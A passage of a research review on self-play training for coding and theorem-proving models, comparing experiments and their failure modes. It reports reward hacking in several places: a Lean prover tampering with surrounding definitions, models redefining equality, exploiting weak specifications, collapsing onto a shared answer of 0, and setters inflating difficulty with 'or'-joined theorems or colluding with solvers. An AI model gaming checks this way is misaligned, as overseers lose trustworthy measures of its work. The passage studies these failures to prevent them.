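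Wei and colleagues also warn that self-play won't improve a model's writing unless the model keeps learning from human text, because nothing keeps two copies of a model writing as people do when they only have to understand each other. They tried having the setter describe its bugs in words, but the descriptions copied the tests, made little sense and converged on the same patterns. They blame the model's limited language ability and a reward that did little to encourage quality or variety.

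Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much grounding a setter needs in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. Their setter could change correct, human-written solutions to short Python tasks in any way. It earned a reward of 1 when the fixer, which used the same weights, repaired the bug in a middling share of four attempts.

Both roles improved at the game. The setter's later bugs were harder for a frozen copy of the fixer, and later versions of the fixer did better against a frozen copy of the setter. But the fixer's success on bugs from other sources rose at first and then declined, most of all on bugs that people had introduced. The setter had drifted towards bugs that were difficult but unrealistic, even though it started from real code throughout.

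Choi and colleagues then added 900 reference bugs. The setter earned extra reward for bugs similar to them, and the fixer sometimes trained on them directly. The table shows the share of bugs that each version repaired.

| Source of the bug | Self-play alone | Self-play with reference bugs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| People editing a model's faulty program | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7% | 21.3% |
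| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The untrained model averaged 25.8%, so self-play alone helped overall. These scores may understate the drift, because Choi and colleagues used validation tasks to choose which version of each model to test, and that tends to pick versions from before the decline. The comparison also favours their method, since the reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test bugs. Neither addition did much by itself. Extra practice for the fixer brought the average to 29.5%, and the similarity reward brought it to 30.9%. Even 50 reference bugs improved the results somewhat.

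Self-play SWE-RL has no such reference set, but its instructions serve a similar purpose. When the setter undoes an old bug fix, it restores a bug that the project actually had.

### What happened in 150 steps

Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not been through reinforcement learning. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues checked by people, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is around two points, so the improvement there is much larger than the noise.

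The model also stayed ahead of a comparison model trained on the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and tests, even though both benchmarks describe their bugs in words and the self-play model never saw such descriptions during training.

Further runs changed one part of the system at a time. When the model trained only on planting bugs, it became worse at fixing them. When it trained only on fixing bugs from earlier self-play runs, it improved less than when it trained on both roles. Wei and colleagues attribute this difference to the constantly changing supply of bugs and to what the model learns by planting them. The fixing-only run lacked both, so comparing it with full self-play can't separate their effects.

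How much the fixer improved also depended on the setter's instructions. When told simply to introduce bugs, the setter tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the fixer improved least. Instructions to delete code worked better, and a mixture of deleting code and undoing past changes worked best.

The solve-rate reward, by contrast, hardly mattered. Results were almost as good in a run where the setter earned 1 for every valid bug and −1 for every invalid one, regardless of how the fixer did. Wei and colleagues suspect that a solve rate based on a few attempts is too noisy to teach the setter much. The reward formula supports this explanation. Even at the best difficulty, the reward for a single bug has a standard deviation of about 0.44, while the average reward is only 0.28 higher at a solve rate of 26% than at 50%.

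This result limits what we can learn from the experiment about the predicted exploits. Wei and colleagues argue for them on theoretical grounds and don't report seeing any. But each exploit requires the setter to learn to control the solve rate, and here it had apparently learned little from the part of its reward based on that rate. A setter that responded more strongly to that part might behave differently, and setters in self-play on mathematical proofs have degenerated.

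The results also don't show that a longer run would be safe. When Wei and colleagues tried to scale up, training became unstable and the model produced gibberish, which is partly why their self-play was limited. They list several possible causes, including poor training settings, the length of the tasks and self-play itself.

### SWE-growth: a teacher that does not learn

A frozen third model can reduce the reward the setter gets from some of its strategies. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added one for a different reason. The fixer learned nothing from most of the planted bugs. In a trial with four attempts per bug, it failed every time on 47 of 63 bugs and succeeded every time on three, so GRPO could use only the other 13, about a fifth, to train it. A stronger model, the teacher, succeeded at least once on 17 of the 47 bugs that the fixer never solved.

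In SWE-growth, the setter and fixer are separate models that start from the same weights. The setter plants bugs in projects with real issues that programmers have already resolved, and it can't change the tests. The fixer and the teacher then make four attempts each, and the system uses the results in two ways:

- If the fixer never succeeds and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the fixer learns to imitate the teacher's repairs.
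- If the fixer, after this imitation stage, succeeds on some attempts but less often than the teacher, it trains on its own attempts with GRPO.

The setter receives a reward of 1 for a bug that qualifies for either use, 0 for a valid bug that doesn't, and a penalty of up to 1 for an invalid bug.

Liang and colleagues don't discuss the random-failure strategy, but their rules make it less attractive. If the setter hid a random failure that neither model could fix, both would succeed equally often on average, and the teacher would do better only by luck. If the four attempts by each model are treated as a single round, such a bug would qualify at most 36% of the time, compared with 87% for an ordinary bug that the fixer repairs 25% of the time and the teacher 75%. Under the reward in Self-play SWE-RL, by contrast, a random failure can earn as much on average as any real bug.

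The teacher does less to stop the setter from concentrating on one kind of bug. The setter could do so for as long as the teacher was better than the fixer at repairing that kind, though the reward would fall once the fixer caught up.

The next table gives the results after the last round of the main experiment. TerminalBench is a set of command-line tasks that were not used in training.

| Training | SWE-Bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
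|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Imitating the teacher on about 6,800 existing tasks | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| Self-play SWE-RL, as reimplemented by Liang and colleagues | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| The same, with the teacher's repairs added | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

Access to a teacher explains only part of the gain, since Self-play SWE-RL with the same teacher did worse. But the differences on SWE-Bench Pro are small. The scores vary by about one point when Liang and colleagues repeat the evaluation, and that figure doesn't include variation between training runs.

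Self-play SWE-RL gained only 1.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro in Liang and colleagues' experiments, compared with 7.8 in the original paper. This is weak evidence against the original result because the experiments differ so much in scale. Liang and colleagues used another model and only 101 source issues, and SWE-growth made just nine GRPO updates in its first full round. Wei and colleagues ran 150 steps, each on about 16 million tokens.

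The setter in SWE-growth did respond to its reward, and its bugs became easier. The teacher solved 39.1% of the untrained setter's bugs on all four attempts, and 60.0% of the trained setter's. The fixer's share rose from 8.7% to 24.0%, which is a drawback because a bug that the fixer always solves is no use for training. But among the bugs that the fixer solved on only some attempts, the teacher did better than the fixer on all nine from the trained setter and on six of the ten from the untrained one. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a setter can learn from how others do on its bugs if the reward gives it a clear enough target.

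A better teacher did not always produce a better fixer. The strongest teacher tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 51.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, but the fixer trained with it reached only 31.1%. That is slightly below the main result, which came from a teacher that scored 38.5%. Even a teacher weaker than the fixer could help, because it only has to solve some of the tasks the fixer fails. On 688 tasks, one such teacher solved 192, while the fixer solved 195 before training and 208 afterwards.

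Liang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a frozen teacher may also cause the system to discard bugs the teacher can't solve, even if the fixer could have learned from them in some other way. When they continued training until progress stopped, the fixer reached 32.0% on SWE-Bench Pro with 101 source issues and 33.3% with 1,000. On TerminalBench, it ended at 17.5% with 101 issues but 16.1% with 1,000.

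## Removing the filter on self-made tasks: a controlled collapse

A model can also invent coding tasks without starting from a software project. In *Absolute Zero* (May 2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model write short Python programs and solve puzzles about them. The Python interpreter supplies the answers, so people don't have to write tasks, tests or solutions. The interpreter also filters out unsuitable programs before they become tasks. Pu and colleagues later tested what happens without that filter.

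### Three puzzles and an interpreter

Each puzzle in *Absolute Zero* involves a program, its inputs and its outputs. The solver sees some of these and has to work out the rest.

| Puzzle | Solver sees | Solver supplies | How the interpreter checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | Output | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input | Runs the program on that input |
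| Induction | Some inputs and outputs, and a message about the program | Program | Runs it on other inputs |

The model starts with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and writes the rest itself. The same model acts as setter and solver throughout. For deduction and abduction, the setter sees a random selection of earlier tasks and is told to write something different.

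A new program must run and return something, avoid a list of risky packages, and give the same output when run twice. If it passes, the setter's reward is 1 minus the solve rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds.

The setter could in principle help the solver by giving answers away. Zhao and colleagues found that the setter's programs sometimes contained comments explaining what the code did, or variables that revealed the answer. When they removed these, performance dropped, so they left them in. Leaving them in probably doesn't lead to collusion, because the setter gets less reward when a task is easy.

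The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. In the three *CompassPlay* runs with the same rewards, the coding average rose by about ten points, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points across runs. Training with the filter was therefore steady for at least 200 steps.

Training the setter contributed little to these gains. In *Absolute Zero*, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model started with an average of 39.8% across coding and mathematics. Training only the solver raised this to 45.4%, and training both roles raised it to 46.8%. Self-play SWE-RL also did almost as well when its setter's reward did not depend on the solve rate.

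### Seven runs

*Survive or Collapse* (May 2026) uses only the first kind of puzzle, in which the setter writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The solver never writes a program during training. The paper uses code generation only to test whether the training carries over to other skills.

Pu and colleagues varied three parts of the system:

- The solver earns reward either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. Under the agreement reward, an answer that appears in k of 16 attempts earns k/16.
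- The setter earns 1 minus the solve rate over eight further attempts. A correct attempt is one that matches either the interpreter's output or the output that the setter itself claimed.
- The filter either admits only programs that run and give the same output twice, or is off, so that any readable proposal becomes a task.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers. For example, ADD(x, MUL(x, y)) gives 15 when x is 3 and y is 4. The table shows the share of outputs that the solver predicted correctly at the end of training. Before training, this share was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

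| Filter | Setter's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

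In Python, all three runs with the filter succeeded and all four without it failed. Scores for predicting a program's input and for writing code followed the same pattern.

The third row is the most surprising, because accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.67 even though neither reward in that run depends on the true output. The filter checks only that a program's output is repeatable, and it does not give that output to the solver.

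This can happen if right answers match each other more often than wrong ones do. At an accuracy of 0.14, about two of 16 predictions are right. If the other 14 are all different, the right answer gets a reward of 2/16 and each wrong one gets 1/16, so training favours the right answer even though it is rare. The method fails when wrong answers match each other.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose ten of the 16 attempts share one mistake, four are right, and two give other answers. GRPO turns the agreement rewards into these advantages:

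| Answer | Attempts | Reward for each | Advantage for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistake | 10 | 0.625 | +0.75 |
| Right answer | 4 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| Other mistakes | 2 | 0.0625 | −1.82 |

Training makes the shared mistake more common and the right answer rarer. Once all 16 attempts agree, every advantage is zero, so the solver gets no signal to correct the mistake.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) analyses a similar reward, which gives 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise. If the same answer stays in the majority and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1, and the remaining probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. This helps when the first majority answer is right, but makes the model converge on a wrong answer when it is not.

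That analysis treats one problem at a time, but a model can also learn a single answer that earns the reward on every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model worked out the correct figure of 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about the top speed of a wheel. All its attempts gave the same answer, so they earned the full reward.

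*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to a direction that problems share inside the model, which causes an update for one problem to affect the others. It cites earlier work in which majority-vote training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. In its own experiments, removing the shared direction from the updates prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. If this explanation is right, self-play is especially prone to collapse because it keeps adding problems.

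Agreement rewards don't always fail, as the filtered runs show. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes it as unsettled when they work, and tries to explain this by whether the errors across a batch of problems have a shared component. Unrelated errors can partly cancel out, but errors from a habit of answering 0 add up.

Pu and colleagues tracked the collapse by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. Without the filter, the difference reached about 1, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps. By then, a developer watching only the reward would have seen an almost perfect score even though nearly every answer was wrong.

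### Programs with more than one right answer

Shared mistakes can't explain the failure of solvers that earned reward for matching the true output. Pu and colleagues attribute that failure to programs without a single true output. For example, this function removes duplicates from a list of words:

```
def unique(words):
    return list(set(words))
```

Python normally orders the words in a set differently each time it starts, so given "ant", "bee" and "cow", the function may return them in a different order in each run. The interpreter records the order from one run as the correct answer, and even a solver that analyzes the program perfectly can only guess that order. Python's display of decimals and a program's side effects can cause similar problems.

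The filter runs each program twice and catches most of those whose output varies. A program with six equally likely outputs would still pass one time in six. Pu and colleagues report that without the filter, these ambiguous programs filled the pool of tasks and the reward stopped carrying information.

An uninformative reward explains why the solver would stop learning, but not why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost nothing. The setter may have contributed to the fall. The paper gives the setter's reward as 1 minus the solve rate, with no exception for tasks that are never solved, so an impossible task earns the maximum, whereas in *Absolute Zero* it earns nothing. Because the two roles share weights, learning to write impossible tasks could also make the solver worse, though the paper doesn't test this.

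The small language helps separate the two kinds of failure because its programs can't have several outputs. Solvers with the agreement reward still collapsed there without the filter, so the collapse doesn't require ambiguous outputs. Solvers with the true reward ended at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting score of 0.53.

The small language still allows programs with no output, such as one that divides by zero. Under the true reward, every attempt at such a task presumably earns 0, so the task has no effect on the GRPO update. Under the agreement reward, the attempts earn full reward if they all give the same arbitrary answer. This may be why the choice of reward mattered so much there.

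These results qualify the paper's main claim that "no reward variant is sufficient once the gate is removed". In the small language, the true reward was enough to prevent collapse. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself acts as a filter by ruling out ambiguous programs. That is reasonable, but it means that preventing collapse requires tasks with one definite answer, and an explicit filter is only one way to get them.

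Avoiding collapse also doesn't mean that a run has learned. The scores in the small language come from 150 problems, so each has a standard error of about four percentage points. That is small enough to confirm the two collapses, but too large to show that the filtered runs, which scored 0.60 to 0.63, did better than the unfiltered run, which scored 0.58.

### A setter that knows the truth

In the unfiltered Python runs with the agreement reward, training collapsed faster when the setter's reward used the true output than when it used the setter's own claim. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They argue that a setter with access to the truth concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, where the solver's attempts agree most easily. The attempts then agree sooner, whether or not the answer is right.

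The reward formulas suggest another explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss. The next table compares the two roles' rewards when the setter's reward uses the true output.

| Solver's attempts | Solver's average reward | Setter's reward |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 1 | 0 |
| All wrong, with the same answer | 1 | 1 |
| All wrong, with different answers | 1/16 | 1 |

Both roles earn the maximum reward only when the solver's attempts agree on a wrong answer. This fits the definition of collusion used for writers and graders, with the setter in the grader's place. A setter scored against its own claimed output has less reason to look for tasks that produce shared mistakes, because it can earn full reward on almost any task by claiming an output the solver won't give.

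This incentive can't be the whole cause, because it was also present in the run with the filter on, where accuracy reached 0.67. The rule for unsolved tasks in *Absolute Zero* would remove the incentive.

The evidence for the paradox is thin, because it comes from comparing how quickly two runs collapsed when both ended near zero. In the small language, the run whose setter used the truth ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that access to the truth makes collapse worse in general.

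### Letting some bad programs through

Pu and colleagues next varied how often the filter let programs that failed the check become tasks. They tried seven rates from 0% to 100% in Python, using the agreement reward and a setter scored against its own claims.

At a leak rate of 5%, the difference between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate output-prediction problems hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

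This collapse did not show up in a broader score that included easier problems and other kinds of task. At a leak rate of 40%, that score was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that only at a leak rate of 70%. A developer who checked only the broader score would have concluded that the solver had learned a little, when it had lost almost all its ability at the task it was practising.

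The leak rate is not the share of bad tasks in training. That share also depends on how many of the setter's proposals fail the check, as a short calculation shows:

| Proposals that fail the check | Bad tasks at 5% leak | Bad tasks at 20% leak | Bad tasks at 40% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 29% |
| 90% | 31% | 64% | 78% |

If the setter begins to write more failing programs, the same leak does far more harm. This is one way a sharp threshold could arise, and it fits the authors' view that bad tasks lead the setter to write more of them.

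Theory for fixed tasks seems to predict a milder result. A filter that accepts every valid program and 40% of invalid ones has a Youden's index of 0.6, and Rad and colleagues showed that as long as the index is above zero, noise only slows learning. Pu and colleagues conclude that self-play needs a much higher index.

But the theory's index measures how well a grader separates right answers from wrong ones, while the index here measures how well a filter separates valid tasks from invalid ones. The solver's grade comes from agreement among its attempts, so when most attempts at a task share a mistake, the grade favours the wrong answer. The grade's own index is then negative, and the theory also predicts that wrong answers will take over. Plesner and colleagues likewise measured tolerance to errors in grades, on problems that people wrote.

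The exact thresholds are uncertain because all the runs used one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars. One result suggests that chance may matter a lot. They trained a model with a strict filter for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. By step 450, its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 under the strict filter. They take this as evidence that loosening the filter does harm even after training has settled. Yet the run with a 5% leak from the beginning scored 0.668, and it is hard to see why a later leak should hurt more.

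The main contrast in Python is much better supported, because 0.67 to 0.71 is far from 0.01 and all seven runs divided according to whether the filter was on. It is not yet known whether larger models, or solvers that write whole programs, would behave the same way.

### Valid tasks can still run out

A filter can ensure that each task has an answer, but it can't ensure a steady supply of useful tasks. In the strictly filtered run with the agreement reward, fewer than 1% of the setter's proposals eventually entered the training pool. Pu and colleagues say most proposals were too easy or too hard for the solver, so the filter wasn't the bottleneck. When both rewards used the true output, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old tasks until step 440, when it stopped improving.

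The position paper *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* reports a similar plateau in experiments on a coding task. It argues that self-play often produces more data without giving the model more to learn.

One reason may be that the model's output becomes less varied. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) reports that entropy fell during training in *Absolute Zero* models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Entropy is zero when a model gives all the probability to one next token and higher when several tokens are about equally likely. It fell more slowly in a 3-billion-parameter version whose setter was not trained, possibly because that model received fewer updates.

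A model that has learned the right answer should be more certain of it, so falling entropy isn't a failure in itself. But if a solver always gives the same answer, GRPO has no differing answers to compare. Chae and colleagues also measured how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. The trained models did better than the originals with few attempts, while the originals did slightly better with many. This would suggest that training had concentrated on solutions the model could already find, but the originals' advantage with many attempts was not statistically significant.

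The setter's entropy stayed above the solver's, and the setter's questions became harder over time. Rewarding the setter most for questions with a solve rate of one half, instead of a lower rate, had little effect on entropy and reduced accuracy by about two points.

Zhao and colleagues had already found that variety was hard to maintain. When they stopped showing the setter earlier tasks, the overall score fell from 46.8% to 43.8%. When they showed it mainly recent ones, they saw signs of "potential collapse". They also tried to build harder programs out of old ones, but this worked poorly because the model often just called the old program and returned its result. Rewarding the setter for programs unlike its examples made no significant difference.

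The clearest measurements of repetition come from mathematics. *R-Diverse* examines the self-play system R-Zero, which takes the solver's most common answer as correct. GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds, and the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84%. Over the last two of five rounds, R-Zero's average mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 42.9%, almost back to the model's 42.6% before training.

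The measured levels of repetition are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. Repetition is also likely to rise somewhat as the stock of old questions grows. Neither problem explains why the share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53% in the *R-Diverse* system under the same test.

That system turns each question into a short program without the original names, so that differences in wording matter less. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits then produces a program much like that for a puzzle about vehicles and their wheels. The system reached 52.6% after five rounds, compared with 49.6% without its memory of earlier questions.

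The measurements show only that R-Zero's new questions resemble old ones. *R-Diverse* describes this as cycling, the pattern that archives of old tests were meant to stop in evolutionary experiments, but it would also happen if the setter never moved on from a few topics. The measurements do suggest that repetition contributed to R-Zero's decline, since both systems take the majority answer as correct and only R-Zero, which has no memory, got worse.

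## Self-play with a proof checker that cannot be talked round

A proof checker can establish that a program meets a written requirement on every input the requirement allows, not just on the inputs in a test suite. It follows fixed rules, so it does not accept a wrong program because it looks convincing, as a language model might. In self-play, however, the requirement itself comes from the setter.

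### What a proof covers

The written requirement, or specification, has two parts. The precondition defines which inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition defines what must be true of the output. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition might be that the list isn't empty. The postcondition would be that the result is at least as large as every element and is itself in the list. If the result didn't have to be in the list, a function that always returns the largest number the computer can store would pass.

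The writer supplies the program and hints for the proof. If the program goes through the list one element at a time, a useful hint is that the best number so far is at least as large as every element already seen and equal to one of them. The checker confirms that this is true at the start, that each step keeps it true, and that it implies the postcondition at the end, so the proof covers lists of every length.

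Such a checker is sound, meaning any program it accepts meets the specification, barring bugs in the checker itself. It also rejects some correct programs, often because they lack the right hint, so it is incomplete.

Soundness does not guarantee that the specification captures what was intended. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates formal verification with a sorting function whose postcondition it describes as requiring the output to be sorted. If that is the whole condition, an empty list satisfies it, just as GenProg's empty list passed the tests for its sorting program.

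### Passing the checker without solving the task

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model also found gaps in the specifications. One specification required only that the result be zero or more, and the model's program returned 0. Another included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model's program called it.

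Tan examined only five tasks closely, so it isn't clear how much of the 58.1% came from such gaps. Tan then used a language model to screen 2,334 tasks for specifications that were unfaithful, gave too much away or were too easy, and about half passed. The reward on these tasks peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The drop from 58.1% doesn't measure the gaming either, because the screening also removed easy tasks.

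A writer can also cheat on the proof without changing the specification. Proof languages usually let a programmer assume something without proving it, which is useful for unfinished work, but a writer that assumes something false can "prove" anything. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) therefore treats both changing the specification and assuming unproved claims as cheating that the training system has to block.

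Blocking them requires care. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, describes training a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The pass rate surged around step 80. The system had checked that each proof compiled and that the theorem matched the original, but the model could edit everything around the theorem, including the definitions it relied on. Meituan's researchers added a check for such tampering and resumed training from step 80. The table shows how 1,024 proofs from each version fared as the checks became stricter.

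| Checks applied | Model that learned to cheat | Model trained with the new check |
|---|---|---|
| The proof compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The surrounding code is also free of tampering | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Even after the repair, about 29% of the proofs that passed the older checks failed the new check. The weakness was in the software around the proof checker. Similarly, the models in *ImpossibleBench* redefined "equals" instead of solving the task.

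The checker's software can also have bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20 that made some unfinished proofs look complete. The bug affected at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

More often, the theorem itself is flawed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems and found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, such as false theorems and premises that contradict each other. Lean's conventions make mistakes easy. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 for whole numbers that can't be negative. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe how the AI system Aristotle solved a version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that was weaker than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

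### Propose, Solve, Verify

Wilf and colleagues' system, PSV, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses Verus, a proof checker for the programming language Rust. A setter writes specifications, and a solver based on the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder writes programs and proofs to meet them. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at every specification collected so far, and Verus checks them.
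2. The original model trains on the accepted programs, with at most one per specification.
3. The setter sees 12 specifications labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible, according to how often the solver succeeded, and writes new ones at a requested difficulty.
4. The system discards duplicates and specifications that Verus can't read, and adds the rest to the collection.

Training only on accepted programs suits an incomplete checker, which rejects some correct programs only because they lack a hint. GRPO would push the model away from every rejected program, including those correct ones.

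The filter in step 4 is weak. It runs Verus on the specification and a dummy program, with checking of that program turned off. Wilf and colleagues say this tests whether the specification is logically consistent, but a well-formed specification that no program could meet would also pass, as would one that every program meets. Impossible specifications only waste computation, since no program for them can enter the training data, while trivial ones can enter it but teach the solver little.

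The setter has no incentive to produce either kind, because it earns no reward. Only the examples in its instructions change. When a model does earn reward for writing specifications, an empty one that passes can outscore a serious attempt that fails, so *SpecRL* (2026) gives empty specifications no reward. Weak specifications are harder to catch. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures and found only four trivial specifications, but 60 that were weaker than the reference.

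Wilf and colleagues tested PSV on three sets of Verus tasks: 274 translated from Dafny, 78 based on MBPP and 85 based on HumanEval. In some runs, they started the collection with the test benchmark's specifications, without the solutions. In others, they started it with the Dafny tasks and tested on a different benchmark. The table gives the share of single attempts that Verus accepted.

| Benchmark | Starting tasks | Prompting only | Training without new tasks | PSV | PSV without checking solutions |
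|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny tasks | Same benchmark | 24.1% | 34.5% | 65.6% | 31.8% |
| MBPP | Dafny tasks | 6.5% | 11.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| HumanEval | Dafny tasks | 7.2% | 11.0% | 16.2% | 7.8% |
| MBPP | Same benchmark | 6.5% | 3.8% | 36.8% | Not reported |
| HumanEval | Same benchmark | 7.2% | 5.6% | 19.1% | Not reported |

These are averages over five runs, and the gains are large. The paper's headline 9.6-fold improvement comes from the fourth row, where the comparison model did worse than prompting alone. The second and third rows better show what the solver learned, because their test tasks were new to it.

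The last column is for a solver trained on all its programs, whether or not Verus accepted them. It lost about half its accuracy and did no better than a model trained without invented tasks, apart from a negligible difference on MBPP. So the invented tasks were useful only when something checked the solutions. This doesn't show that proofs are better than tests, because Wilf and colleagues compared proof checking only with no checking.

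Variety in the setter's examples mattered more than difficulty labels. Always showing the setter the same examples lowered the average score by 10.6%, while removing the difficulty labels lowered it by 5.6%. The setter had only loose control over difficulty. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at tasks meant to be easy and 36% at tasks meant to be hard. Spreading 1,000 invented tasks over five rounds instead of one raised accuracy on the Dafny tasks from 21.0% to 42.3%.

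Wilf and colleagues call their training signal "non-exploitable", but that is true only of the check that a program meets its specification. The benchmarks rely on the same checker, so weak specifications would inflate the scores as well as the rewards. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in the Dafny collection have conditions that make them trivial to verify, and it kept only 67 after screening. That makes the 65.6% hard to interpret, but it casts less doubt on the gains on MBPP and HumanEval, whose tasks came from other sources.

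### Three roles for long runs

PSV's setter never trains, so it has no reward to exploit. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied what happens over a long run when the setter does train. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), tries to prove as many as possible of 3,323 Lean theorems. It has three roles, all starting from the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2:

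- The solver makes eight attempts to prove each theorem.
- The setter reads a theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved and writes a simpler, related one for practice.
- The judge, which Bailey and colleagues call the Guide, scores the quality of the setter's theorem.

The roles have separate weights. The solver and setter train throughout, while the judge stays frozen after a short stage that teaches it to format its answers.

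The setter's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by a quality score. With s for the solve rate, the difficulty score is 1 − s, except that theorems the solver never proves, and those among the easiest 30% in the batch, score zero. The quality score is

relevance (0 to 5) + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Complexity runs from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the quality score is zero. Here are some invented examples, assuming none is among the easiest 30%:

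| Setter's theorem | Proved in | Difficulty score | Quality score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related, with a simple conclusion | 4 of 8 attempts | 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Related, with four unrelated claims joined by "or" | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated, with a simple conclusion | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Related, with a simple conclusion | 0 of 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The quality score rules out the tangled theorem, which would otherwise have earned more than the first. It is less strict about relevance, so an unrelated theorem can earn as much as a related one if it is harder.

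### Theorems joined by "or"

When Bailey and colleagues removed the quality score, the setter's theorems degenerated. After about four million proof attempts, the setter began to write long conclusions that joined several claims with "or". The share of such theorems rose above 80%, compared with under 10% in the original set, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length.

Joining claims with "or" might raise the setter's difficulty score without making the mathematics any deeper. Suppose the solver can prove a certain claim 90% of the time, so the claim earns the setter a score of only 0.1. The setter adds three claims that can't be proved and joins all four with "or". The new theorem is still true, because one true part is enough. But if the solver can't tell which part to prove and picks one at random, it succeeds only 22.5% of the time, and the score rises to 0.775. This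 is close to the "tunnel-vision" strategy that Wei and colleagues predicted for their bug-planting setter, and here it appeared in a real run.

Two earlier systems, Minimo and STP, had similar trouble. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that Minimo's setter wrote longer and more complicated theorems instead of deeper ones, and that STP needed rules to filter out inelegant theorems.

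The degenerate theorems gave the solver more to train on, since many of them were provable, but it solved fewer of the original theorems. The loss was surprisingly small. To compare long runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems solved at least once:

share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the number of attempts so far, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M and B set where and how steeply the curve rises. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the quality score and 65.5% without it.

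That gap of 1.6 points is barely more than the uncertainty. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data changed the ceiling by about 1.1%, and leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%. But the version with the quality score was ahead throughout, which is better evidence than the fitted ceiling.

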